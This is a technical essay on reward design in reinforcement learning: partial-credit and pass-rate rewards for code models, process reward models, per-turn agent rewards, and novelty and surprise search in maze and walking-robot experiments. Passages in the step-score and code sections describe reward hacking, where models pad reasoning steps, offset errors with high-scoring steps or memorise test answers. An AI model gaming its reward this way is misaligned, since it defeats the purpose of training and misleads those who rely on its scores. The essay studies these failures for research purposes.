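Here μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. An update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. A related method, RLOO, subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward of the other answers in the group, and doesn't divide by σ.

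If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with an all-or-nothing reward for code, and this happened in 60–70% of groups.

Partial credit creates differences within these groups. For code, designers can reward the share of tests passed or earlier signs of progress. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything, and reserves the last 0.4 for passing tests. For mathematics, a second model called a process reward model can score each step of the reasoning. For an agent that works over several turns, such as one that looks up a flight booking and then changes it, designers can reward each turn.

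### A group in which the wrong programs win

Suppose a model writes four programs for a problem with large inputs. Three use brute force, which passes the easiest 70% of the tests but is too slow for the rest. The fourth uses the right, fast algorithm but has a bug and passes only 20%. The average reward is 0.575 and the standard deviation is 0.217, so the slow programs each get an advantage of +0.58 and the fast one gets −1.73. Training therefore suppresses the right approach. With an all-or-nothing reward, all four programs would score zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

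The share of tests passed is a deceptive reward here, because a finished version of the fast program would score 1. When three rewards are equal and one is lower, GRPO always gives advantages of +0.58 and −1.73, even if the scores are 70% and 69%. In RLOO, the fourth program's advantage would shrink from −0.5 in the original example to −0.01 with the one-percentage-point gap.

*RefineRL* (2026) squares the share of tests passed before the first failure, to make easy early gains worth less. Squaring the scores in the example changes nothing, because the group still has three equal rewards and one lower one. It does help once the model finds a complete solution. If a finished program replaces one of the slow ones, GRPO gives these advantages:

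| Program | Share of tests | Squared share | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, passes 70% (two programs) | +0.17 | −0.04 | −0.58 |
| Fast but unfinished, passes 20% | −1.57 | −1.37 | −0.58 |
| Finished | +1.22 | +1.46 | +1.73 |

A reward equal to the share of tests passed still reinforces brute-force programs after a correct program has appeared. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, the DeepCoder team rewarded only programs that passed every sampled test, so that the model would not learn to print memorised answers or handle only simple cases. This removes the reward for memorising some of the answers. But if a program can pass the whole suite by memorisation, the reward is misspecified with or without partial credit.

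### How often partial credit misleads

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards on three models in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained each model on 3,521 programming problems, sampling 16 answers per problem at each update, and tested it on 403 others. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Model and method | One attempt, all or nothing | One attempt, share of tests | 16 attempts, all or nothing | 16 attempts, share of tests |
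|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit sped up early learning in the first of these comparisons, but the advantage disappeared. With 16 attempts, partial credit did slightly worse in all four, solving seven to nine fewer problems.

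To find out why, Li and colleagues took 392 problems for which none of the model's 16 answers passed every test, and got a correct program for each from a stronger model. An update based on the share of tests each answer passed barely changed the probability of the correct program, because some answers raised it and others lowered it, and these effects largely cancelled.

A language model then sorted the answers into those that were fixable and those that took the wrong approach. Both kinds occurred in 318 problems, and in 116 of these the best wrong-approach answer passed more tests than the best fixable one. One problem was to compute, for every position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers. A program that multiplied everything into one enormous integer and then divided by the number at each position passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time.

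These labels may exaggerate the problem, because the judge compared each answer with a single correct program and counted a different algorithm as a wrong approach. In the other 202 problems, the best fixable answer did at least as well. So the reward was deceptive on some problems and useful on others, which would explain why it made so little difference overall. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a similar result for a 32-billion-parameter model, where partial credit made the reward smoother but did not raise the final solve rate.

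Easy tests are part of the cause. Wang and colleagues call a test easy if more than 80% of the model's programs pass it. In 53% of the problems in TACO, their source of training data, over 90% of the tests were easy before training began. A program can therefore score well on these problems without passing any of the hard tests.

Their method, VeRPO, gives each test a weight of about e^(−αρ)/n, where ρ is the share of programs that pass it, n is the number of tests of similar difficulty, and α sets the emphasis on hard tests. Suppose the problem in the example has ten tests, the slow programs all pass the same seven, and the fast one passes two of the other three. With α = 1, the slow programs score about 0.47 and the fast one 0.78, so the ranking reverses. But if the fast program's two passes are among the same seven tests, it still scores lowest, because reweighting only helps if the right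 approach already passes a test that the wrong one fails.

In training with up to four attempts per problem, the methods solved these percentages of a set of programming-contest problems from Codeforces:

| Reward | Solved |
|---|---|
| All or nothing | 31.6 |
| Share of tests | 29.4 |
| VeRPO's weighted tests | 37.6 |
| Weighted tests and full-pass reward | 40.4 |

VeRPO also changes other parts of the training. Without the partial credit for weighted tests, the model solved 34.7% of problems, so that credit accounts for about 5.8 of the 8.8 points gained over the all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit can therefore raise the final result if it directs the model towards the tests it still fails.

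Shortcuts may create few true traps and still catch many learners. *RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign* (2026) analyses a simplified learning problem small enough to check every policy, up to 1.1 billion. A pattern in the inputs makes a shortcut possible. More than 99.99% of the local optima could be escaped through changes that did not lower the reward. But a simulated search, which was not a language model, ended in one of the others in about one run in eight, so these few traps must have had large basins of attraction.

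### Partial credit first, then all or nothing

The case for partial credit is stronger when a model never finds a complete solution. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this with DELTA, a collection of programming problems. One group of problems uses an invented language for factories that sort robots by the colours on a tape. In the HAS family, the factory must accept only tapes that contain a given pattern of colours. The model Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each.

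The model made no progress when trained with the all-or-nothing reward from the start. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 updates and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Sun and colleagues then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The model had therefore been stuck far below a better-scoring solution that it could learn. This happens with a deceptive reward, but a reward that had merely become uninformative could produce the same result.

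Each update used 16 answers to each of 48 problems, or 768 in total. At a success rate of one in 10,000, a correct program appears about once every 13 updates. The all-or-nothing reward then gives that program an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the other 15 answers in its group −0.26. Groups with no correct program don't change the model, so it no longer learns to favor programs that pass only the easy tests. The first stage only has to make correct programs common enough to appear in these samples.

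Partial credit doesn't always lead to a complete solution. On PREPEND, a harder problem family in DELTA, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never solved a problem completely. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found that dense rewards also failed on a graph-search task that the starting model never solved, but adding easy instances worked. The easier problems have to be relevant, though. In DELTA, practice on recognising patterns prepared the model for the HAS family, but practice on comparing numbers, which was about as difficult, did not.

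Li and colleagues found that staging the reward made little difference. They rewarded the model for the share of tests it passed during the first 256 of 768 updates, then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The model solved 40.6% of the test problems in one attempt and 57.8% in 16, compared with 40.6% and 57.6% with the all-or-nothing reward throughout. The model could already solve many of the training problems, so the first stage was probably less necessary. Fading out a progress reward for robots similarly depends on whether the policy has started to succeed.

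Another option is to use the dense reward only to find solutions. In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) repeatedly train a copy of an agent on dense rewards and let it attempt the task. They rescore its attempts using only the task's own reward, and the best attempts make up an eighth of the original agent's training data. A misleading dense reward can waste the copy's attempts, but it doesn't directly reinforce bad behaviour in the original.

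With a small Qwen2.5 model, this raised the success rate by 5.7 percentage points over GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and by 5.5 points on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Both methods used the same amount of data per update, but training the copy requires extra computing.

### Scores for reasoning steps

Step scores can also mislead when they are added together. Suppose one solution has steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another has three steps that each score 0.6. The first has the higher total, 2.8 against 1.8, even though one of its steps is probably wrong. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how such a sum lets a model make up for errors with a few high-scoring steps, or keep producing "thinking" steps without solving the problem.

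This is reward hacking, because the model has raised its score in a way nobody wanted. *Stop Summation* (2025) introduces PURE, a method that scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step instead of the total of its step scores. With PURE, the solutions above score 0.1 and 0.6, and padding can't raise either score. Training on step scores with PURE reached about the same performance as training on checked answers, with 30% as many updates.

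The minimum still depends on the accuracy of the process reward model. In the PURE experiments, wrong solutions with high scores made training collapse. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used PURE with a process reward model trained on labelled examples, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training collapsed within 50 iterations. The paper attributes this collapse to reward hacking too, so it is not evidence that step scores trap a model below a better-scoring solution.

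### Rewards for each turn

The evidence is less clear for agents that hold long conversations or play games. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained an airline customer-service agent based on Qwen3-30B-A3B. It completed 58% of test conversations before training, 68% after training with a reward for the outcome alone, and 54% after training with additional rewards for each turn.

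They attribute 70% of the 14-point gap to a lower learning rate in the dense run, which leaves about 4 points, or eight of the 200 test conversations, for other causes. They also found that the updates contradicted the turn rewards. Looking up information earned a reward of 0.3, but in failed conversations the penalty for the outcome was larger, and on average training discouraged lookups the agent needed. The problem was how the method combined the rewards, so neither deception nor reward hacking describes it well.

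Lookups were equally common in successful and failed conversations, so Modecrua and colleagues stopped rewarding them. After this and other corrections, the agent completed 69.5% of conversations, only three more than with the outcome reward.

The effect of denser rewards can also depend on the learning method. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares three reward schedules in TextWorld, a set of text-based games. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.29 before training and reached these scores afterwards:

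| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (completion only) | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 1.2 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

With a reward about every three steps, PPO did not improve the score, while RLOO nearly doubled it. We can't tell from the scores alone whether PPO was stuck in a local optimum, but a designer who tested only PPO might have blamed the reward.

Some failures that researchers call traps don't come from a misleading dense reward. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on simple games, including a box-pushing puzzle and a frozen lake. The models improved at first, then began to repeat the same phrases in their reasoning, and their performance collapsed. Wang and colleagues call this an "echo trap". On the frozen lake, the spread of rewards within each group fell sharply after 40 PPO updates, and the average reward collapsed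 after 90. This collapse suggests unstable training, because a model at a local optimum would keep its score and a model hacking its reward would raise it. Training only on the half of the starting situations with the most varied rewards prevented the collapse.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a related failure in which the model writes much the same reasoning whatever the prompt. They trace it to prompts for which all attempts earn nearly the same reward. The reward then has little influence on the update, and the terms that keep the model close to its original behaviour and its wording varied take over. Denser rewards might even help in such cases by separating good attempts from bad ones. In *CriticSearch* (2025), an agent that answers questions by searching for information collapsed after about 400 updates when rewarded only for its final answer, and giving credit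 for individual searches largely prevented this.

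## Novelty search and the maze experiments

Most of the remedies so far keep a misleading reward and add something to offset it. Sibling Rivalry, for instance, rewards an attempt for ending near the goal and far from where another attempt ended. Novelty search ignores progress towards the goal and rewards each candidate only for how much it differs from many others. Lehman and Stanley introduced the method in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008) and tested it more thoroughly in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011).

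### How the algorithm works

The designer first chooses a behaviour description, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, this can be the two coordinates of the place where it stopped. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Run a candidate and record its behaviour description.
2. Calculate its novelty, the average distance to the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
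3. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
4. Choose the most novel candidates as parents and make altered copies of them.

The formula for novelty is:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μ_k)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour of x in behaviour, μ₂ the second nearest, and so on. The program also checks whether each candidate has solved the task, but only so that the search can stop once one has.

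Suppose four robots stop in different cells of the small map with the U-shaped wall. The table compares each robot's old reward, which is the negative of its straight-line distance to the goal, with its novelty for k = 2.

| Robot | Column, row | Distance reward | Two nearest robots | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3 (dead end) | −3.00 | 1.00 and 2.83 away | 1.91 |
| 2 | 3, 3 | −4.00 | 1.00 and 2.00 away | 1.50 |
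| 3 | 1, 3 (start) | −6.00 | 2.00 and 2.24 away | 2.12 |
| 4 | 2, 5 | −5.39 | 2.24 and 2.24 away | 2.24 |

Robot 1, which is in the dead end, has the highest distance reward. Robot 4, which is on the way round the wall, has the highest novelty, but robot 3 comes second even though it ended where it began. With a threshold of 2, robots 3 and 4 enter the archive. A fifth robot that also stops at column 2, row 5 has a novelty of (0 + 2.24)/2 = 1.12. If it instead reaches column 4, row 5, its novelty is 2, although its distance reward of −3.61 is still lower than robot 1's.

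The archive records earlier behaviours. Without it, a population could leave one part of the maze and later earn novelty for returning. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, the novelty score needed to enter the archive started at 3, fell by 5% whenever 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry, and rose by 20% when more than four candidates entered in that time. Each candidate also had a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its score.

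Finding neighbours takes longer in a large archive, but Salehi (2021), in *BR-NS*, warns that a badly chosen size limit can bring the cycling back. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (2022) identifies another use for the archive. Distances between behaviours don't always reflect how easily evolution can get from one to another, so a population may spread in some directions but not others. A large enough archive let the search go back past its starting point and cover the directions it had missed.

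Other versions add the most novel candidates to the archive, or add candidates at random (*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, 2020). Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015), in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, compared these choices on six mazes, with 180 runs for each combination of settings. Random additions gave the highest success rates and covered the mazes more evenly. With k = 5, having no archive worked about as well as the best settings with one, so the archive seems less essential than the original account suggests. The worst results came from having no archive and averaging the distance to the whole population. Lehman and Stanley's value of k = 15 was the best, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, for every type of archive.

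The basic method has changed little. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) uses the same score and an archive with a fixed threshold, but searches for varied test functions instead of robot controllers.

### Why it is neither random search nor enumeration

Unlike random search, novelty search uses the behavior of earlier candidates to choose which ones to build on. The first robot to get round a corner becomes a parent, and some of its offspring may get further along the new corridor.

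The theoretical paper *Novelty search* asserts that novelty search eventually behaves like a uniform random search in the space of behaviours. This is very different from trying random networks. Suppose the area around the goal covers 1% of the maze floor, but only one random network in a million makes the robot stop there. A search that drew final positions evenly would hit that area about once in 100 tries. Novelty search can't draw positions directly, because nobody knows in advance how to change a network so that the robot stops in a chosen place. It has to reach an even spread through mutation and selection, which can take many evaluations.

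There are far fewer distinct behaviours than networks. Networks can grow without limit, so a search could never try them all, but a vast number of them bring the robot to a stop in the same place and therefore have the same behaviour description. Once the archive contains that place, other networks that lead there score low for novelty, so the search tends not to explore more of them. The walls and the time limit also restrict where a robot can stop.

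Lehman and Stanley combined novelty search with NEAT, an algorithm that evolves both the connections of a neural network and their strengths. NEAT starts with small networks and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection. It labels each addition so that crossover can line up matching parts of two parents. It also groups similar networks into species and reduces competition between species, which gives a new structure time to improve.

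Because the networks start small, the search finds simple behaviours first, when a robot can be novel by hitting a different wall. Once the population has used up the easy ways to be different, the remaining new places are harder to reach and may require larger networks. Lehman and Stanley argue that this gives the search a sensible order, from simple to complex.

NEAT is helpful for novelty search but not necessary. Gomes and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary genetic algorithm that evolved the 232 weights of a fixed network. Novelty search did about equally well with both algorithms when each had a suitable mutation rate. With the ordinary algorithm, however, the designer has to choose a suitable network in advance, whereas NEAT builds one during the search.

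### The medium and hard mazes

The robot in Lehman and Stanley's study had six rangefinders, which measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions, and four sensors that acted as a compass for the goal. Its network had two outputs, one for turning and one for driving. The robot had 400 time steps, and it solved the maze if it finished within five units of the goal.

The maze experiments compared three ways of choosing parents. The first used fitness, defined as a constant minus the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal. The second used novelty, describing behaviour by the robot's final position and measuring difference by the squared distance between positions. The third chose parents at random. NEAT's other settings were identical, and each run lasted up to 250,000 evaluations, equivalent to 1,000 generations of 250 robots. The robot could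 sense the direction of the goal in all three cases, so novelty search ignored the goal only when selecting parents.

Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal. On the medium maze, a robot could beat the fitness of a dead end by going part of the way along a winding route. On the hard maze, it had to pass through areas of much lower fitness first. This table shows the results of 40 runs with each method:

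| Parents chosen by | Medium maze solved | Average evaluations, medium maze | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Fitness | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
| Chance | 21 | not given | 4 |

The successful novelty runs on the hard maze took 35,109 evaluations on average. A later passage in the paper gives a different count of successful fitness runs, four, but with either count the gap between the success rates of novelty and fitness is far too large to be due to chance.

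On the medium maze, fitness was slower than novelty but clearly beat random selection, so it provided some useful guidance. On the hard maze, it did no better than chance. The final positions are better evidence than these counts that fitness misled the search, because an uninformative score would have produced much the same counts. In typical fitness runs, the final positions clustered around the dead ends, while in novelty runs they were spread more evenly across the maze. Speciation in NEAT already preserved genetic variety in every run, so that variety was not enough to avoid the dead ends.

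On the medium maze, the networks found by novelty search averaged 24.6 connections, compared with 66.7 for those found by fitness-based search. Lehman and Stanley suggest that compact solutions may be hidden behind deceptive parts of the fitness landscape. A simpler explanation is that NEAT adds connections as it runs, and the fitness runs lasted three times as long. The novelty runs on the hard maze fit this explanation, since they took more evaluations than the novelty runs on the medium maze but fewer than the fitness runs there, and their average of 33.5 connections also fell between the two.

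### Controls on the hard maze

Lehman and Stanley then varied the hard-maze experiment to find out what novelty search depended on.

| Change | Result with novelty search | What the result rules out for this maze |
|---|---|---|
| Archive limited to 250 entries | 40 of 40 runs solved | That success requires an ever-growing archive |
| Description of 400 numbers | No significant loss of performance | That the description must be short |
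| Final position rounded to a grid | All but 4 of 960 runs solved within 500,000 evaluations | That the description must be precise |
| Fitness used as the description | 11 of 40 runs solved | That any description will do |
| Two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 runs solved | That the method works without limits on behaviour |

In the first control, once the archive was full, each new entry replaced the oldest one. The search took 38,324 evaluations on average, not significantly more than with the unlimited archive. Old entries may matter less once the population can no longer easily return to the places they record.

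For the 400-number description, Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's two coordinates at 200 moments during the run, so two robots that finished in the same place by different routes counted as different. Even so, the search did not get trapped in endless variations of the same route. They credit NEAT for this, because erratic routes generally require more complex networks, which NEAT produces only after simpler ones.

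The grids ranged from 2 by 2 squares to 2²⁴ by 2²⁴, with 40 runs for each. All robots that stopped in the same square had the same description. Only the two coarsest grids slowed the search noticeably. The search was slowest with the 4-by-4 grid, which distinguished just 16 behaviours, and took 117,107 evaluations on average. Within a square, the search moves at random. But as soon as one robot enters a new square, that robot is more novel than the rest, and the search continues from there.

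Fitness made a much worse description, because it gives the same value to every position at the same straight-line distance from the goal. A robot in a dead end can have the same description as one on the far side of a wall with an open route ahead. If the search finds the dead end first, the second robot no longer counts as novel. Novelty search with this description still solved more runs than maximising fitness, 11 against 3 or 4, but the difference is barely significant in a one-sided test.

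With two of the maze's outer walls removed, a robot could drive into the empty space outside and count as novel just by leaving in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the corridors. Novelty search solved 5 of 100 runs in this maze, not significantly more than the 2 solved by maximising fitness. It had lost nearly all the advantage it had with the walls in place, although maximising fitness still did poorly.

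A time limit still restricts how far a robot can drive in such a maze, but the reachable area may be enormous. Gomes and colleagues estimated that 99.5% of the reachable area in their own open maze was irrelevant to the task. Lehman and Stanley expect similar trouble in pattern classification, where a program can label examples in countless ways, with no walls or physical laws to limit them. Novelty search is practical only if the task restricts behaviour enough that a reasonable share of new behaviours are useful.

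### What the description has to separate

Lehman and Stanley concluded that merging behaviours does harm when it hides stepping stones, the intermediate solutions from which a better one can be reached. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, made this idea more precise by arguing that two candidates should share a description if their descendants have similar chances of reaching each level of fitness. Merging candidates with different prospects can discard the better one, while separating those with the same prospects makes the algorithm explore both for no benefit.

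The test used a 100-by-100 grid without obstacles. A simple genetic algorithm moved four points around the grid in small random steps, starting from one corner, and only the first point had to reach the opposite corner. Each version ran 70 times, for up to two million evaluations.

| Behaviour description | Result |
|---|---|
| All four points | 29 runs failed |
| First point only | 63,440 evaluations on average |
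| First point, with equivalent positions merged | 27,427 evaluations on average |
| First point, with unlike positions merged | 64 runs failed |

The equivalent positions were mirror images across the diagonal from the start to the goal, so they had the same prospects. The last version folded the grid along the other diagonal, which gave the goal the same description as the start. Both folds halved the number of possible descriptions, but the first more than doubled the speed of the search and the second nearly always made it fail.

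They also tried rounding positions to larger squares, as Lehman and Stanley had done. This never sped up the search, and it slowed it once the squares were larger than the steps mutation could take. Neighbouring positions already had low novelty relative to each other, so merging them saved little work.

The irrelevant points on this grid did great harm, although the 400-number description in the hard maze did none. Salehi gives a general reason to expect trouble, which is that distances to nearest neighbours become less meaningful as the number of dimensions grows. Kistemaker and Whiteson suggest that the hard maze avoided this trouble because a robot's earlier positions were strongly correlated with its final one. The extra numbers therefore added little new information, and two robots that finished close together had usually taken similar routes.

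To check this, they compared describing a run by its final position alone with describing it by eight positions recorded during the run. On the hard maze, where the correlation was high, the two descriptions performed about equally well. On the medium maze, where it was lower, the final position alone was better. But on a new star-shaped maze, where the correlation was only slightly higher than on the medium maze, the final position alone was much worse.

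Their explanation for the star maze is speculative. Many robots got stuck in its narrow corridors, so very different networks ended in nearly the same place. Some of those networks may have been much closer to a solution than others, but their final positions did not show which. A description of behavior that works well in one maze can therefore work poorly in another, even with the same robot and goal.

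A description can also separate many behaviours and still give little help in reaching the goal. *Quality Diversity* (2016) describes a robot by the compass direction it faced most often in each fifth of its run. A population of robots can show every combination of directions without any of them reaching the goal. In two harder mazes, novelty search did worse than maximising fitness when it used this description, but better when it used the robot's final position.

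### How much the description gives away

The final position was a convenient behaviour description for this task, because a search that keeps finding new places to stop in a closed maze will eventually stop at the goal. A critic could therefore argue that the description already contained much of the solution. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) states that the designer has to tailor the behaviour description to the problem, using prior knowledge of the system and the task.

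Lehman and Stanley reply that the comparison was fair because both fitness and novelty depended only on distances from the robot's final position to other points. They had also written in 2008 that they did not mean to imply novelty search was easier to set up than a search for an objective.

The reply is correct about what the experimenters measured, but fitness reduces the final position to one number, the distance to the goal. When novelty search used only that number to describe behaviour, it solved 11 of 40 runs. Seeking new values of the number instead of maximising it therefore gained seven or eight runs, and replacing it with the full position gained another 28. On this maze, most of the advantage came from a description that distinguished different places. Precision mattered little, since even the coarse grids worked. They grouped places that were close together, whereas fitness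 grouped places that could be on opposite sides of the maze.

Choosing the final position still requires less knowledge than basing fitness on walking distance, which needs a map. A designer using novelty search only has to know that location matters, not which locations lead to the goal. Kistemaker and Whiteson make the same distinction between knowing which features of behaviour affect fitness and knowing how.

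They nevertheless conclude that novelty search depends on knowledge closely tied to fitness, and that finding a good description may be as hard as solving the original problem. Their own criterion is of little practical use because it requires knowing how well a candidate's descendants will do. Gomes and colleagues mention later work that reduces the need for task knowledge by building descriptions automatically from a robot's sensor readings and motor commands. *Quality Diversity* suggests testing a description by running novelty search with it and checking whether it beats a search that maximises fitness. This test is simple, but it requires at least two full searches, and by then the designer may already have a solution.

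## Novelty search on a walking robot and in later tests

Lehman and Stanley also tested novelty search on a simulated two-legged robot in their 2011 study, because new behaviour is less obviously useful for learning to walk than for getting through a closed maze. A maze robot that stops somewhere new has often learned to get round another corner, whereas a robot learning to walk can fall over in countless ways.

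### Why distance misleads a walker

The robot had round feet, two knees, and two hips that could each swing in two directions. Its network received only two signals, which showed whether each foot was touching the ground. It had no information about whether the robot was leaning. Each test lasted 15 simulated seconds or until the robot fell. Fitness was the squared distance between the starting and final positions of the robot's centre of mass.

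Walking requires rhythm and balance at the same time. Lehman and Stanley point out that nearly all random networks, and small variations on them, make the robot fall. If one of them swings the legs rhythmically, the robot still falls, so the network gets no reward for the rhythm.

The scoring rule also rewards a robot for throwing itself forward without any stepping rhythm. Each leg has two 0.33-metre segments, so a stiff forward fall could plausibly move the centre of mass by about 0.6 metres. That fall would score 0.36, while an early attempt at stepping that tips over after 0.3 metres would score 0.09. A lunge with a step or two before the fall would score higher still. The reward is deceptive rather than misspecified, because a robot that walks for the full 15 seconds can travel much further than one that lunges.

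Researchers usually make this task easier by imposing symmetry or a rhythm on the legs, or by starting with a simpler version, but Lehman and Stanley did neither.

### The biped experiment

The novelty search runs recorded the robot's position once a second as its offset from the start along two horizontal axes. Each offset was squared, as in the fitness score, but kept its sign. Fifteen samples gave a description of 30 numbers. If the robot fell, the position where it fell filled the remaining entries.

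Suppose one robot lunges two metres and falls within two seconds, while another walks the same distance at a steady speed in 15 seconds. Both have a fitness of 4. But the forward entry for the fifth second is 4 for the first robot and about 0.44 for the second, so they count as different behaviours in novelty search. A new way of falling can score as high for novelty as a new way of walking.

Both methods used NEAT with identical settings. The table shows the results of 50 runs with each.

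| | Novelty | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 4.04 m | 2.88 m |
| Standard deviation | 2.57 m | 1.04 m |
| Best gait | 13.7 m | 6.8 m |
| Runs ending in a rhythmic gait | 80% | under 60% |
| Average network connections | 87.5 | 272.9 |

The difference in average distance is statistically significant, but much less dramatic than the result on the hard maze. If the distances followed bell curves, a novelty run would beat a fitness run only about two times in three. The gap is wider among the best gaits. Only three fitness runs produced a robot that travelled more than four metres, roughly the average distance for novelty search. Novelty search was ahead even early in the runs, when one might expect a direct search for distance to lead.

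More than 40% of the fitness runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, which Lehman and Stanley identify as local optima. NEAT could produce better walkers, and did when they changed only how it chose parents. The networks from the fitness runs were also about three times as large as those from the novelty runs. Longer runs could explain a similar difference in the mazes, but this is less likely for the biped because it had no goal that could end a run early.

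Novelty search had timing information that the fitness score lacked. Lehman and Stanley consider the comparison fair because both scores came from the robot's position, and because adding timing to the fitness score would have favoured a particular style of walking. The second point is a good reason to leave timing out of the fitness score, but the comparison still doesn't show whether the improvement came from ignoring distance or from the extra timing information.

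Unlike the fitness runs, the novelty runs ignored distance and preserved differences in how the robots moved from second to second. Either change could have kept early rhythmic steppers in the population. On the hard maze, most of novelty search's advantage came from its more detailed behaviour description. Lehman and Stanley report no control that separates the two effects for the biped, such as novelty based only on final position, or selection for distance that also protects robots with unusual timing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that distance alone is a poor guide to walking, but weaker evidence that a search should ignore distance.

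### Replications and the trap of fixed habits

Jean-Baptiste Mouret replicated the maze results in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. Lehman and Stanley write that this algorithm did nothing to preserve genetic variety and started with random network structures instead of minimal ones. The replication is further evidence that novelty search works without NEAT. Selecting for novelty alone produced solutions fastest, while combining novelty with fitness produced more precise ones.

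Lehman and Stanley also applied novelty search to genetic programming, which evolves programs instead of networks. Novelty search outperformed objective-based search on a version of the maze and on a standard test in which an artificial ant looks for food.

Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues (2009), in *How Novelty Search Escapes The Deceptive Trap Of Learning To Learn*, studied networks that can change during their lifetime. Early in evolution, a fixed habit can score better than a clumsy attempt at learning. They tested the networks in a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left and a right arm. For example, suppose an agent makes 20 trips and goes left on the first. A large reward is in the left arm for the first ten trips and in the right arm for the last ten, and the other arm always holds a small reward.

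| Strategy | Large rewards collected |
|---|---|
| Always go left | 10 |
| Switch arms after a large reward, stay after a small one | 2 |
| Stay after a large reward, switch arms after a small one | 19 |

An agent with the second strategy already uses the last reward to choose its next turn, and would collect 19 large rewards by only reversing its reaction. Selection by fitness would discard it in favour of an agent that always goes left. Novelty search can keep it if the behaviour description records the sequence of turns, because no fixed habit produces the same sequence. Risi and colleagues report that novelty search significantly outperformed fitness-based search in a T-maze with adjustable deceptiveness.

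### Surprise search in harder mazes

Novelty search rewards a robot for ending far from where others have ended. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, instead rewarded robots for ending far from where a program predicted they would end. The program groups each generation's final positions into clusters, then predicts each cluster's next centre by extending a straight line through its centres from the last two generations. A robot's score is its average distance to the nearest one or two predicted centres.

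On the small map with the U-shaped wall, if a cluster's centre moved from column 2, row 3 to column 3, row 3, the program predicts that it will move next to column 4, row 3, the dead end. A robot that stops there scores 0, one that stops at column 2, row 5, on the way round the wall, scores 2.83, and one that never leaves the start scores 3. Surprise search, unlike novelty search, can therefore reward a return to familiar places if the population was heading elsewhere.

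Gravina and colleagues used the medium and hard mazes from the 2011 study and added two harder ones. Each method had 100 runs per maze, with up to 75,000 evaluations on the first two mazes and 250,000 on the others. These are the numbers of runs solved:

| Maze | Shortest route | Fitness | Novelty | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 240 units | 71 | not stated | 100 |
| Hard | 360 units | far below 61 | 93 | 99 |
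| Very hard | 442 units | 0 | 85 | 99 |
| Extremely hard | 552 units | 0 | 48 | 67 |

And these are the average numbers of evaluations:

| Maze | Fitness | Novelty | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 48,186 | 19,814 | 16,084 |
| Hard | 73,643 | 28,493 | 23,566 |
| Very hard | no solutions | 115,600 | 76,261 |
| Extremely hard | no solutions | 178,045 | 154,794 |

The averages apparently count a failed run as having used its full budget, since the average for fitness-based search on the hard maze is just under the limit. If so, successful runs on the extremely hard maze took about 100,000 evaluations with novelty search and 108,000 with surprise search. Surprise search's average there would be lower only because more of its runs succeeded. On the very hard maze, its successful runs were also faster, taking about 75,000 evaluations compared with 92,000 for novelty search.

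The predictions contributed to this success. When the program measured distances from the current clusters instead of predicted ones, it solved the very hard maze in 88 runs and the extremely hard one in 39, similar to novelty search's results. Gravina and colleagues suggest that returning to an area with a different and perhaps larger network may help, but they had no direct evidence for this. On the extremely hard maze, surprise search's final networks averaged 158 connections and novelty search's averaged 42, so success did not require small networks.

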